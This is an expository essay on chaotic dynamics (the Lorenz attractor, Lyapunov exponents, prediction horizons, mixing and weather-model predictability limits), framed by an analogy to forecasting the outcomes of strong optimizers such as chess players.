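# Predictable destination, unpredictable path: chaotic attractors and strong optimizers

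## Attractors, chaos and two kinds of forecast

Meteorologists cannot say whether it will rain in Paris at noon two months from now, but they can say how often it rains there in that month and how warm the afternoons usually are. The atmosphere is the standard example of a chaotic system. It obeys fixed physical laws, but small errors in measuring its present condition grow until a detailed forecast is no better than a guess. The MIT meteorologist Edward Lorenz (1975), in *Climatic Predictability*, put the limit for forecasting day-to-day weather at a few weeks. That limit does not apply to forecasts of the climate, meaning the statistics of many different states of the atmosphere.

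Chess offers a case that looks similar. An amateur watching former world champion Garry Kasparov play a lesser grandmaster cannot predict Kasparov's moves, but can expect him to win. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, used this example in *Belief in Intelligence*, on the site Read the Sequences, and drew a general claim from it about strong optimizers. An optimizer is a system that selects actions for their effect on some goal.

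For both the weather and a strong chess player, we can predict the destination but not the path. The chess player may resemble a chaotic system in some exact sense, so that the same reasoning supports both forecasts, or the two may be alike only in how we describe them. Dynamical systems theory has precise terms for the weather's side of the comparison, so this section introduces those first.

### States, rules and attractors

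A dynamical system is a mathematical model consisting of a set of possible states and a rule for how the state changes with time. The set of states is called the state space, and each state is a point in it. The angle and speed of a swinging pendulum determine its state, so its state space has two dimensions. A trajectory, or path, is the sequence of states the system passes through from a given starting state.

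The rule is deterministic if a given state always has the same future, a property that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008) calls unique evolution. Chaotic systems are deterministic in this sense. Two trajectories can therefore never cross, because the crossing point would be a single state with two futures. A perturbation is a small push that moves the state off its trajectory. It may die out, persist or grow.

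In a system without friction, a region of starting states changes shape as the rule carries every point forward, but its volume stays the same. Where there is friction, viscosity or heat loss, the volume typically shrinks, and the system is dissipative. The philosopher Charlotte Werndl (2009), in *What Are the New Implications of Chaos for Unpredictability?*, notes that on the standard definition only dissipative systems can have attractors. A frictionless pendulum keeps its initial energy for ever, so its behaviour in the distant future still depends on how it began. Friction removes that dependence. Friction alone would also bring everything to rest, so the interesting cases also have a steady supply of energy, which the physicists Motter and Campbell (2013), in *Chaos at fifty*, compare to a child kicking to keep a swing going.

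An attractor is a set of states that trajectories from a surrounding region approach and then stay near. Werndl gives three formal conditions: the system's rule must carry the set exactly onto itself, every trajectory that starts in some neighbourhood of the set must come arbitrarily close to it, and no smaller part of the set may satisfy the first two conditions. Grebogi, Ott and colleagues (1984), in *Strange Attractors That Are Not Chaotic*, require only that almost every nearby starting point lead to the attractor, meaning that the exceptions together occupy zero volume. This looser condition is useful because chaotic systems usually have a few exceptional starting points.

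An attractor's basin of attraction is the set of starting states whose trajectories end up on it. A system may have several attractors, each with its own basin. Motter and Campbell describe a strongly damped pendulum, driven at a regular rhythm, that ends up rotating either clockwise or counterclockwise depending on where it starts. A forecaster has to know which basin such a system is in to predict its destination.

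Attractors come in four kinds. A fixed point is a single state, such as that of a pendulum stopped by friction. A cycle is a loop of states that the system repeats with a fixed period, as the pendulum of a wound clock does. A quasi-periodic attractor combines two or more rhythms whose frequencies are not in a ratio of whole numbers, so the motion is regular but never exactly repeats. On a chaotic attractor, the motion never settles into any of these patterns, and trajectories that start close together separate exponentially until they are about as far apart as the attractor's size allows.

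### The Lorenz equations

The example that runs through most of the literature comes from Lorenz (1963), in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*. At the time, some researchers put irregular flow in fluids down to irregular forcing from outside. They had a reason: in a dissipative system with linear equations, constant forcing leads in the end to a constant response. Lorenz wanted to know whether nonlinear equations could produce endless irregularity under constant heating. He took a model of a fluid layer, warm below and cool above, and cut it down to three variables:

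dx/dt = σ(y − x)

dy/dt = x(ρ − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − βz

Here x is the intensity of the convection, and its sign gives the direction in which the fluid turns. The variable y is proportional to the temperature difference between rising and sinking currents, and z measures how far the temperature profile from bottom to top departs from a straight line. The constant σ compares the fluid's viscosity with its capacity to conduct heat, ρ is the strength of the heating relative to the level at which convection begins, and β depends on the proportions of the convection cells. Lorenz, who wrote r and b for ρ and β, chose σ = 10, ρ = 28 and β = 8/3. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy prints the xz term in the second equation with a plus sign. This is an error, and not a harmless one, since with a plus sign the two states of steady convection described next would not exist.)

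With these values the equations have three steady states. One is the origin, where the fluid does not move. The other two, at z = 27 with x and y both about 8.5 or both about −8.5, represent steady convection in one direction or the other. All three are unstable. Steady convection loses its stability once ρ passes about 24.74, so at 28 the smallest perturbation sends the system away from it. Every trajectory still ends up trapped in a bounded region, because dissipation outweighs heating at large values. Lorenz calculated that during one typical circuit around a steady state, any small volume of starting states contracts to about 0.00007 of its original size. The states that remain in the long run must therefore fill no volume, even though the system cannot settle into a steady state.

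Lorenz followed one trajectory for 6,000 steps on an early computer. It started close to the motionless state, overshot, and then came near one of the two states of steady convection, around which it oscillated in slowly widening turns. Near step 1,650 it crossed over, made one turn around the other steady state and came back. From then on it crossed between the two at irregular intervals, after one, two, three or more turns.

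The printed points all lay close to a pair of curved surfaces, one for each spiral, which seemed to join along their lower part. From some angles the figure looks like a butterfly's two open wings. Each wing has a hole around its steady state, and a trajectory that has left the hole does not return to it. Lorenz also tried starting points well away from the surfaces, and those trajectories soon reached the surfaces too. There are exceptions of the kind that Grebogi and colleagues allow for. A trajectory that starts with x and y exactly zero moves straight to the motionless state and stays there, but the smallest perturbation in x or y sends it to the surfaces instead.

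The surfaces appeared to join, which was puzzling because trajectories that obey a deterministic rule cannot merge. Lorenz concluded that each surface is really an infinite stack of surfaces packed extremely close together. A shape with such detail at every scale is called a fractal. Motter and Campbell give the attractor's dimension as roughly 2.06, slightly more than a surface's 2 and far less than a solid's 3. Lorenz considered his evidence strong but not a proof. Werndl reports that mathematicians have since proved that the attractor exists and has zero volume.

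### Strange is not the same as chaotic

The name "strange attractor" came eight years later, in Ruelle and Takens's *On the Nature of Turbulence* (1971). They described how a fluid, as it is driven harder, goes from rest to steady flow, then to periodic flow, and finally to turbulence. The physicists Landau and Lifschitz had earlier treated turbulence as quasi-periodic motion with a growing number of frequencies. Ruelle and Takens objected that small changes to the equations will generally destroy such motion, though they conceded that it might still occupy a real share of the range of driving strengths. They described another sort of attractor that survives small changes, and called it "strange". Locally it is a piece of surface multiplied by a Cantor set, which is what remains of a line segment after removing the middle third, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on without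 end. This is the same kind of layering that Lorenz had inferred for his two wings.

"Strange" originally described an attractor's shape, while "chaotic" describes how trajectories move. Grebogi and colleagues showed that either can occur without the other. The logistic map, which replaces a number x between 0 and 1 by rx(1 − x) at each step, is chaotic for many values of r, but its attractor is then a few ordinary intervals with no fractal structure. To get a strange attractor without chaos, they built a map in which x becomes 3 tanh(x) cos θ at each step while the angle θ advances by a fixed irrational fraction of a full turn. Its attractor is too jagged to count as a curve. But the Lyapunov exponent for x, which is the average exponential rate at which neighbouring trajectories separate, was negative, at −1.059, so differences in x shrink.

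Examples of this second type are fragile. In about twenty trials, Grebogi and colleagues let x influence the advance of the angle, and the strange non-chaotic attractor never survived. Even a coupling of one part in ten thousand replaced it with a periodic orbit or with chaos. They conjectured that such attractors hardly ever occur except in systems driven at two unrelated frequencies. This partly explains why many authors, including Werndl, call any attractor with chaotic motion strange. Here "strange" keeps its geometrical meaning. The strange attractors discussed here, including Lorenz's, are also chaotic, and their chaotic motion, not their shape, makes their paths unpredictable.

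"Chaotic" has no agreed definition either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, scientists usually use a positive Lyapunov exponent as the criterion, but every proposed definition has counterexamples. The criterion is good enough for the Lorenz equations, since nobody disputes that they are chaotic.

### Forecasting a state and forecasting a distribution

A forecast of the state starts from a measurement of the present and runs the rule forward to predict the state at a given time. Mathematically, this is an initial value problem, and *Committor Functions for Climate Phenomena at the Predictability Margin* (2021) explains that weather forecasting has this structure. For a chaotic system, the forecast is useful only up to a prediction horizon, after which the error in the initial measurement has grown too large.

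A forecast of the set is weaker. For the Lorenz equations, the forecast is that after a while the state will lie extremely close to the two wings and outside the two holes. This rules out nearly all of the state space and needs almost no information about the initial state, but it leaves open where on the wings the state will be.

A forecast of the distribution also gives the share of time the system spends in each part of the set. Some of these shares follow easily from the equations. The Lorenz equations stay the same when the signs of x and y are both reversed, so in the long run a typical trajectory spends half its time with x positive and half with x negative. Because z stays bounded, its average rate of change over a long run tends to zero, and the third equation then implies that the long-run average of xy is 8/3 times the long-run average of z. This holds for any starting point, even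 one from which nobody could hope to compute the state at time 1,000.

Such statements rest on an invariant measure, a probability distribution over states that the system's rule leaves unchanged. If a million copies of the system started out distributed this way, each copy would move, but the overall pattern would stay the same. Werndl distinguishes two ways to read the probabilities. On the time-average reading, the measure of a region is the share of time that one trajectory spends there in the long run. On the ensemble reading, it is the share of many trajectories, each with a different starting point, that are in the region at one moment. The first reading corresponds to saying that it rains on a third of June days, and the second to saying that a particular June day far in the future has a one-in-three chance of rain.

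A distribution forecast is useful in practice only if it does not depend on the exact starting point. *Applications of large deviation theory in geophysical fluid dynamics and climate science* (2021) argues that chaos is what makes it possible to define a climate at all, because almost any trajectory that starts near the attractor eventually visits its regions with the same long-run frequencies. The forecaster does not need to know exactly where the attractor lies.

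A middle range begins after the prediction horizon and lasts until the system's initial state no longer affects the forecast. *Committor Functions for Climate Phenomena at the Predictability Margin* calls this range the predictability margin and studies it in a model of El Niño, the recurrent warming of the tropical Pacific. A forecaster can give only probabilities in this range, but they may still differ from the long-run ones. In 1975 Lorenz made a different division, which is easy to confuse with the one drawn here. His predictions "of the first kind" describe how the climate will change over time, and those "of the second kind" describe how it would differ under other conditions, such as twice as much carbon dioxide in the air. Both kinds forecast statistics rather than the weather on a given day.

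When an attractor is a fixed point, forecasting the attractor also forecasts the state, because the attractor contains only one state. When it is a cycle, the forecaster also needs the phase to predict the state, but an error in the phase does not grow. Chaos is the only one of the three cases in which small errors grow until the forecaster can no longer predict the state, even if the attractor is still predictable.

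Expecting Kasparov to win means forecasting that the final position will be in the set of positions that count as wins for him, without forecasting which one. That set is enormous, but a draw or a loss would still refute the forecast. In his essay, Yudkowsky equates a belief in Kasparov's superior skill with the amount of probability one puts on that set. In both cases, the states that count as the destination can be called the target set, whether they form an attractor or a class of outcomes such as "White has won".

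## Why the path cannot be forecast

In many systems a small error in the initial measurement stays small, but in a chaotic system it grows until the forecast is useless. The time this takes, called the prediction horizon, depends mostly on how fast errors grow and much less on how accurate the measurement is.

### Lyapunov exponents and the prediction horizon

Suppose that a system's true state and a forecaster's measurement of it are a small distance apart, and that the same rule carries both forward. If d(t) is the distance between them at time t, *Introduction to chaos and diffusion* gives the largest Lyapunov exponent as a double limit:

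λ = lim (t → ∞) lim (d(0) → 0) (1/t) ln[d(t)/d(0)]

The limit of zero starting distance has to be taken before the limit of infinite t, so that the trajectories stay close together however large t becomes. Two trajectories on an attractor can never be further apart than the attractor is wide. With a fixed starting distance, the logarithm would therefore stop growing while t kept increasing, and λ would come out as zero even for a chaotic system.

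A system has as many Lyapunov exponents as its state space has dimensions. For the Lorenz equations with the usual constants, *Lyapunov Exponent Spectrum Software* lists 0.906, 0 and −14.57. The positive exponent is the rate at which neighbouring trajectories separate along the wings. The zero exponent applies to the direction of motion, since two points on the same trajectory, one slightly ahead of the other, neither separate nor approach in the long run. The negative exponent is the rate at which trajectories approach the wings. The three add up to −13.67, which is −(σ + 1 + β), the rate at which volumes contract. Errors can therefore grow in one direction while the volume of possible states shrinks.

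The horizon follows from the largest exponent. Let d be the initial error and D the largest error the forecaster will tolerate. While the error is small, its size after time t is about d·e^(λt). Setting this equal to D and solving for the time gives

T = ln(D/d)/λ

For the Lorenz equations, D = 10 is a generous tolerance, since the steady states at the centres of the two wings are only 24 apart. With this tolerance, an initial error of 10⁻⁶ gives a horizon of about 17.8 time units, or some 25 circuits around a wing. Reducing the error to 10⁻¹², a million-fold improvement, extends the horizon by about 15.3 time units, to about 33.0. Each further correct digit adds about 2.5 time units, no matter how many digits are already correct.

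### Twelve bounces of a pinball

*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) derives the same kind of limit for a system simple enough to analyse with school geometry. Three disks of radius R stand at the corners of an equilateral triangle on a flat, frictionless board, with a gap of L between any two. The ball moves at constant speed and leaves each disk at the same angle at which it arrived.

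Let b be the distance by which the ball's line of approach misses the centre of a disk. The ball strikes the disk at an angle θ from that line, where b = R sin θ. A second ball on a parallel line, shifted by a small distance db, strikes at an angle that differs by dθ = db/(R cos θ). After the bounce, the two paths diverge at an angle of 2dθ. The balls travel at least L before reaching the next disk, so by then they are at least 2L·dθ apart. Because cos θ is at most 1, this distance is at least (2L/R)·db.

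With R = 2 cm and L = 5 cm, each bounce multiplies the error by at least 5. Heninger starts with an error of 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about the diameter of an atom. After 12 bounces it has grown by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, to 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so a ball predicted to hit the centre of a disk could miss it. The calculation leaves out errors in the ball's velocity, as well as the slope and bumpers of a real table, all of which would make prediction harder. Heninger concludes that nobody can predict more than 12 bounces, and uses the result to argue that there are limits to what a superintelligence could do.

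The figure of 12 assumes that the smallest possible error is the diameter of an atom. Heninger justifies this with Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, but the principle is much less strict for an object as heavy as a pinball. It would allow someone to locate the centre of an 80-gram steel ball to within roughly 10⁻¹⁷ metres, ten million times more precisely, without making its velocity too uncertain. The disks would need equally exact edges, which is impossible because they are made of atoms. Even if this precision were attainable, it would move the horizon only from 12 bounces to 22, because ten million is about 5¹⁰.

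### Uneven growth

The horizon formula uses one rate for the whole attractor, but *Predictability* points out that the rate varies along the path. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an error that is multiplied by 4, 3, 1/3, 4 and 2 over five steps. The error grows 32-fold overall, an average factor of 2 per step, even though it shrinks on the third step. Similarly, the logistic map with r = 4 has a slope of 4 − 8x at x, so a small error nearly quadruples when x is close to 0 or 1 and shrinks when x is between 0.375 and 0.625.

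The Lorenz attractor also has regions in which all small errors shrink while the trajectory remains there. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Lyapunov Exponent*, the same is true of several other well-known chaotic attractors. Some stretches of a path are therefore much easier to forecast than others. Weather forecasters use this by running a model many times from slightly different starting states, all compatible with the observations. If the runs in the ensemble stay close together, forecasters can trust the forecast for longer than usual.

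The encyclopedia goes further and calls it folklore that errors in chaotic systems grow exponentially on average. Strictly, the exponent describes infinitely small errors over infinite time, so a real error, which has a definite size, may grow at a rate that no exponent captures. The horizon formula is best treated as an estimate of the typical horizon, and it can be badly wrong for a particular starting state.

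A positive exponent is also not enough for chaos. If a map multiplies x by 1.1 at each step, every error grows by 10 per cent per step, so λ = ln 1.1, or about 0.095. But x grows just as fast. Starting from 0.5, it reaches about 6,890 after 100 steps, and a measurement error of one part in a thousand is still one part in a thousand. The map is not chaotic because its trajectories are not confined. In a chaotic system, neighbouring trajectories separate inside a limited region, which is possible only if the dynamics also fold them back on themselves. Repeated stretching and folding scatters the states compatible with a measurement over the whole attractor.

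### What is special to chaos

Werndl asks what kind of unpredictability chaotic systems have that other deterministic systems do not. She rejects the usual answers because each either applies to systems that are plainly not chaotic or excludes some that are chaotic.

No measurement, however precise, can keep a forecast of a chaotic system within a given error for all future time. The same limit applies to the map x → 1.1x, which is not chaotic, and to many regular systems that stay bounded. In these bounded systems, trajectories circle at slightly different speeds, so two neighbours drift apart slowly and steadily until they are on opposite sides of the loop.

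A more popular answer is that errors in chaotic systems grow rapidly or exponentially. Here too x → 1.1x is a counterexample. Requiring the system to be bounded would rule it out, but Werndl points out that this would also exclude some chaotic systems. For the reasons given above, chaotic systems also don't always show rapid error growth over a finite period. She also rejects a proposal based on algorithmic complexity, which measures how far a program can compress the record of a trajectory, because systems in which small errors stay small can have positive complexity too.

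The philosopher Peter Smith instead found the novelty in the combination of a predictable attractor with growing errors. Werndl agrees that strange attractors have both features but denies that the combination is distinctive of chaos. Chaotic systems without friction have no attractors, and some regular systems have both features. She describes a plane in which every trajectory outside a certain disc approaches it, and every trajectory inside circles around the centre. If the speed of rotation varies with the distance from the centre, a small initial error eventually makes the angle unpredictable, even though the destination is predictable. A predictable destination with an unpredictable path is therefore not by itself evidence of chaos.

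Her own answer is mixing. A drop of ink in a glass of water spreads until every part of the glass contains the same share of it, and in a mixing system any set of starting states spreads over the state space in the same way. Formally, let μ be the invariant measure and let A and B be any two regions. The system is mixing if the probability that it is in A now and in B after n steps tends to μ(A)·μ(B) as n increases. Dividing by μ(A) gives the version that matters for forecasting:

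P(in B now, given in A n steps ago) → P(in B)

For any precision ε, after enough steps, knowing that the system was once in region A changes the probability of a later event by less than ε. Region A must have a measure above zero, but this is no real restriction, because a measurement always leaves a range of possible states. Werndl concludes that the new feature of chaos is that all sufficiently distant past events are approximately irrelevant to the probability of any event one wants to predict.

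One example is a map on the numbers between 0 and 1 that multiplies the number by ten at each step and drops the whole part, so 0.314159… becomes 0.14159… . A forecaster who has measured the first six digits knows five digits of the next state and four of the one after that. After six steps the measurement no longer helps, because every possible next digit has a probability of one in ten, as if nobody had measured anything. In the rotating disc, by contrast, a forecaster who has lost track of the angle still knows the distance from the centre, so the old measurement always remains relevant.

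Werndl reports a proof that the motion on the Lorenz attractor is mixing. Knowing that x is positive now helps predict which wing the state will be on a moment later, but for the distant future, the probability that x is positive tends to one half whatever was observed. Mixing alone does not determine how soon this happens, because the number of steps depends on the regions and on ε. Recent events can remain highly relevant to a prediction.

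The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos Definition Counterexamples* objects that a definition of this kind would count many linear systems with infinitely many dimensions as chaotic, even though errors in them do not grow in the expected way. It also mentions frictionless systems that are not mixing as a whole because their state space contains both regular and irregular regions. Werndl's paper applies the definition to each irregular region separately, but concedes that the evidence for mixing there is mostly numerical. These objections challenge mixing as a definition of chaos, but do not affect what it implies for forecasts of a mixing system.

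### The limit of weather forecasting

Nobody can compute the atmosphere's forecast horizon from exact equations, so estimates come from models. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the traditional two-week limit to a 1966 report by the meteorologist Jule Charney and colleagues, who extrapolated from an early computer model of the global circulation in which errors doubled every five days. At that rate, an error grows only about sevenfold in two weeks, and halving the initial error would extend the forecast by another five days.

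Lorenz gave a more discouraging argument in 1969. Errors on the scale of a single thundercloud grow much faster than errors on the scale of a storm system, and then spread to the larger scales. The horizon formula does not cover this case, because it assumes that all small errors grow at the same rate. *An extension of the Lyapunov analysis for the predictability problem* replaces λ with a rate λ(δ) that depends on the size δ of the error, and the horizon becomes

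T = ∫ dδ/(δ·λ(δ)), taken from d to D

If λ(δ) rises fast enough as δ shrinks, T stays finite even for a vanishingly small initial error. Suppose halving the error once adds a day to T, halving it again adds half a day, the next halving adds a quarter, and so on. However many times the error is halved, the total gain never exceeds two days. Meteorologists call this the "real" butterfly effect, to distinguish it from the ordinary exponential growth in Lorenz's three equations, where every halving adds the same amount of time.

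Later simulations have changed the estimated limit only a little. Vonich and Hakim cite one study in which cutting today's initial errors to a tenth would extend forecasts for the middle latitudes to about 15 days. In other studies, simulations that started almost identically took 17 days to reach their maximum difference in the middle latitudes and more than 20 days in the tropics.

Vonich and Hakim's own experiment used GraphCast, a Google DeepMind neural network trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather. GraphCast predicts the atmosphere six hours ahead, then uses that prediction as the input for the next one. Vonich and Hakim chose 732 starting times, two for each day of 2020. For each, they adjusted the starting state in many small steps until GraphCast's forecast matched the weather that followed as closely as possible. The adjustments were about as large as the usual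 errors in estimating the state of the atmosphere. They cut the ten-day error by 86 per cent on average and by 77 per cent in the worst case. For 61 of the starting times, Vonich and Hakim repeated the procedure with more precise arithmetic and 32 days of later weather. These runs had useful skill, by the customary measure, for 27.5 days and detectable skill for 33.

These runs show that starting states exist from which GraphCast can follow the real weather for about a month. Nobody could have issued them as forecasts, because the method needs the later weather in advance. Finding such a starting state without hindsight is much harder. The difference between two GraphCast runs that start almost alike doubles about once a day. At that rate an error grows a billionfold in 30 days, so a forecaster would have to know the right starting state almost perfectly.

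The adjusted states may be closer to the truth, or they may merely compensate for GraphCast's own errors. When Vonich and Hakim tried them in Pangu-Weather, another machine-learned model, the improvement peaked at 21 per cent on day four, compared with 62 per cent in GraphCast on the same day. In November, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026) reported a test that left the starting states alone and adjusted a small set of numbers inside GraphCast instead. Across 36 starting times in 2017, this reduced the ten-day error by 76 per cent, compared with 79 per cent from adjusting the starting states. A close fit to the later weather is therefore not enough to tell whether the error came from the starting state or the model.

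To separate the two, Vonich and Hakim adjusted both together and accepted a change to the starting state only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast. The accepted starting states cut the error by 31 per cent in GraphCast and 21 per cent in Pangu-Weather, which narrowed the gap between the models from 64 percentage points to 10. Much of the original gain had apparently been specific to GraphCast. Correcting the model separately for each day of the forecast produced an even closer fit, 87 per cent, but some of that may be overfitting to a single stretch of weather. They write that this "raises uncertainty" about their earlier view that the month-long runs are evidence of a longer natural limit.

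The models may also lack the process that is supposed to set the limit. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, found that machine-learned weather models are chaotic but do not show the real butterfly effect, in which errors grow faster the smaller they start. They attribute this to training data that leave out small and fast motions. To test this, they used the Lorenz 96 system, with 8 slow variables coupled to 256 fast ones. Networks that learned from the slow variables alone, at long time steps, had a Lyapunov exponent about eight times too small, so comparing two runs of such a network would make the horizon look roughly eight times too long. Networks that learned from complete data got the exponent about right, but their forecasts of the slow variables were worse.

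Hassanzadeh and colleagues saw a similar trade-off in Pangu-Weather, which comes in four versions with different time steps. Errors in the one-hour version grew more like those in a physics-based model than errors in the 24-hour version did, but its forecasts stayed skilful for only 2.0 days, compared with 9.3. Chaos may not explain the whole difference, since the one-hour version takes 24 times as many steps and each step can add its own error.

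In their 2025 paper, Vonich and Hakim had suggested another explanation for the missing butterfly effect. Small-scale errors may hardly affect the large-scale flow, in which case a model can safely ignore them. They could point out that their runs had matched the real weather, not just another run of the same model. The Lorenz 96 results count against this explanation, because errors in that system's slow and fast variables grow at the same rate. But Lorenz 96 is a toy model, and Hassanzadeh and colleagues themselves warn that a machine-learned model is not wrong merely because it disagrees with a physics-based one.

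Other recent tests also found that small errors behave oddly in these models. Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*, ran nine of them for a simulated year and found that the stable ones remove small-scale noise from their inputs. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, examined four newer models that produce ensembles, using forecasts from a single day in June 2021. Errors spread to larger scales in all four, as they should, but the models struggled to reproduce the fast initial growth of small errors. The evidence for this second result is limited because, at a scale of about 400 km, three of the models started with errors that were already as large as they could get. Only the fourth, NeuralGCM, could have shown the growth at that scale, and it did not.

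Two weeks remains the practical limit for day-to-day forecasts, and whether the atmosphere's large-scale flow could be predicted a month ahead is an open question. Dong and Mengaldo (2026), in *S2S-JEPA*, still call the range from two weeks to two months a "predictability desert". In that range, their model forecasts only the slowly varying parts of the atmosphere, not the fine detail. Its skill is comparable to that of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts' physics-based ensemble, and it does better on several measures in weeks five and six.

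## Why the attractor can still be forecast

In the Lorenz system, errors shrink in one direction of the state space about sixteen times as fast as they grow in another. This shrinking brings trajectories onto the same thin set, wherever they start.

### Stretching inside a shrinking volume

The three Lyapunov exponents, 0.906, 0 and −14.57, describe how a small ball of starting states near the attractor typically changes shape. After one time unit, the ball is about 2.5 times as long in one direction, unchanged in a second and about two million times thinner in the third. Its volume has fallen by a factor of about 860,000.

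The stretching varies from place to place, but volume shrinks everywhere at the same rate, σ + 1 + β. *Lyapunov Exponents of Two Stochastic Lorenz 63 Systems* (2017) uses the sum of the exponents to check numerical work. A rough method gave exponents of 0.874, −0.080 and −14.460, all slightly wrong, but their sum was right to within 0.001.

Over ten time units, the stretching can turn a ball a thousandth of a unit across into a strip more than 8 units long, a third of the distance between the centres of the two wings, while the ball's volume shrinks by a factor of about 10⁵⁹. The attractor's dimension can also be calculated from the exponents, using a formula by the mathematicians Kaplan and Yorke. Two directions do not shrink, and the growth in one of them offsets a fraction 0.906/14.57, or about 0.06, of the shrinking in the third. Adding this fraction to the two gives 2.06, the dimension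 Motter and Campbell report.

### A region that no trajectory leaves

Shrinking volume does not by itself keep a system within bounds, since a ball of states could become ever thinner while stretching to infinity. The proof that this does not happen uses a function V, which measures a kind of squared distance from the point x = y = 0, z = 2ρ:

V = ρx² + σy² + σ(z − 2ρ)²

Susits and Tóth (2024), in *Rigorously proven chaos in chemical kinetics*, work out how V changes along a trajectory. Its rate of change is 2ρx·dx/dt + 2σy·dy/dt + 2σ(z − 2ρ)·dz/dt. After substituting the Lorenz equations, the terms in xyz cancel, and so do the terms in xy. What remains is

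dV/dt = −2σ[ρx² + y² + β(z − ρ)² − βρ²]

The bracket is positive everywhere outside the ellipsoid ρx² + y² + β(z − ρ)² = βρ², so V falls there. Inside the ellipsoid V can rise, but with the usual constants it never exceeds about 33,500 there. Susits and Tóth therefore take the region where V is below 200², or 40,000, which contains the whole ellipsoid. On and outside this region's boundary, V falls at no less than some fixed rate, so every trajectory from outside enters the region in a finite time and none can leave. The region is large, with x within 37.8 of zero, y within 63.2 of zero, and z between about −7 and 119.

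Contraction further narrows where trajectories can end up. The trapping region has a volume of about 633,000 cubic units. The trajectories that start in it occupy 0.73 cubic units after one time unit and less than a millionth of a cubic unit after two. Each of these shrinking sets lies inside the earlier ones. The states common to all of them form a set of zero volume, which every trajectory approaches.

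Susits and Tóth needed the bounds to construct chemical reactions that are provably chaotic. The Lorenz variables can be negative but concentrations cannot, so they shifted the variables by 100, 100 and 10 units. Any trajectory that starts in the shifted trapping region stays there, so its concentrations never reach zero. They could not do the same for the Lü system, a close relative of the Lorenz system, because nobody had proved bounds for it at Lü's original constants.

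Proving that a trapping region exists shows only where trajectories end up. It leaves open the possibility that they all settle into one very long cycle, or that they spend their time differently depending on where they began. Forecasting the distribution requires ruling this out.

### The same averages from almost every start

A system usually has many invariant measures. For example, the map that multiplies a number between 0 and 1 by ten and drops the whole part keeps a trajectory that starts at 1/3, or 0.333…, there for ever, so a distribution with all its weight on 1/3 is invariant. The even distribution over the whole interval is also invariant, and it is far more useful because it describes the long-run behaviour of trajectories from almost every starting point. For all starting numbers except a set of zero length, each of the ten digits turns up a tenth of the time in the long run.

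The useful kind is a physical measure. Luzzatto, Melbourne and Paccaut, in *The Lorenz attractor is mixing*, define it by the condition that

lim (T → ∞) (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ h(u(t)) dt = ∫ h dν

for almost every start close to the attractor. Here u(t) is the state at time t, h is any continuous function of the state, such as its z-coordinate, and ν is the measure. The left side is the average of h along one trajectory. The right side is the average of h over the attractor, weighted by ν, and does not depend on the starting state.

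Luzzatto and colleagues also call this a Sinai–Ruelle–Bowen (SRB) measure. Others define the term more strictly. Caby (2026), in *Existence of SRB measures for some Rössler systems*, requires the measure to have a positive Lyapunov exponent and a density along the stretching directions. On the Lorenz attractor, the same measure meets both definitions.

To see why almost all starting points share the same long-run averages, we can record only the points where trajectories near the attractor cross a flat surface, which they do repeatedly. Curves run across this surface such that two points on the same curve get closer together at every later crossing, so their long-run averages are equal. The averages can therefore depend only on which curve a crossing point lies on, and a single number between −1 and 1 identifies that curve. This reduces the three-dimensional system to a map from this number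 to its value at the next crossing.

This map stretches any interval of starting numbers, however short, until it covers at least half of the range, and the next crossing carries that half over the other. Suppose that some starts had a long-run average of z above 24, that others did not, and that both groups had positive length. Then the first group would fill almost all of some tiny interval. Dropping the first few crossings does not change a long-run average, so the later positions of these starts also belong to the first group. Because the stretching spreads the interval over the whole range and roughly preserves proportions, the first group would fill almost the whole range. By the same argument, so would the second group. Both cannot be true, so one of the groups must have zero length.

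The long-run average of z itself has to be computed numerically. *Bounding averages rigorously using semidefinite programming* (Goluskin, 2016) reports a simulation of one chaotic trajectory over ten million time units, during which it made more than 13 million turns around the two steady states. The average of z was about 23.55, which is 0.87223 times its value of 27 at those states. Two trajectories that start a millionth of a unit apart have separated completely after about 18 time units, but the average of z tends to about 23.55 on both.

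The exceptional starting points lead to different averages. A trajectory that starts exactly at a steady convection state has an average z of 27, and one that starts at the motionless state has an average z of 0. The attractor also contains infinitely many unstable cycles, each with its own averages. Goluskin compared 1,424 of them and found that, for every quantity he examined, some cycle or steady state had a higher average than the chaotic trajectory and another had a lower average.

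Some limits hold for every trajectory without exception, and a short calculation gives one of them. It extends the argument that linked the averages of xy and z. Writing ⟨ ⟩ for a long-run average, and setting the average rates of change of x², z, y² and z² to zero, gives

⟨xy⟩ = ⟨x²⟩ and ⟨xy⟩ = β⟨z⟩

⟨y²⟩ = β(ρ⟨z⟩ − ⟨z²⟩)

The average of (x − y)² cannot be negative, and by the first relation it equals ⟨y²⟩ − ⟨x²⟩. Substituting the other relations gives ⟨z²⟩ ≤ (ρ − 1)⟨z⟩. So ⟨z⟩ is at most ρ − 1, or 27 with the usual constants, because ⟨z²⟩ is at least ⟨z⟩². Goluskin credits this bound to Malkus and used computers to find similar bounds for more complicated averages. His best upper bounds for eighteen quantities were all either exact or within about 1 per cent of the highest average he knew of.

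A forecaster also needs to know how long a trajectory must run before its averages approach their long-run values. Araujo, Galatolo and Pacifico's *Statistical properties of Lorenz like flows, recent developments and perspectives* reviews results for idealised versions of the Lorenz flow. A central limit theorem holds for these flows, so the typical error in an average over time T shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, as it does for repeated coin tosses. The volume of starting points whose average is still off by more than a given amount falls exponentially with T.

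### What Tucker proved

For decades, most of this was known only for idealised models. Mathematicians in the 1970s could not analyse Lorenz's equations directly, so they built geometric models with the features the equations appeared to have, including the contracting curves and the stretching map. They proved that these models have strange attractors, but not that the equations behave like the models. Warwick Tucker proved that they do, in work announced in 1999 and published in full in 2002.

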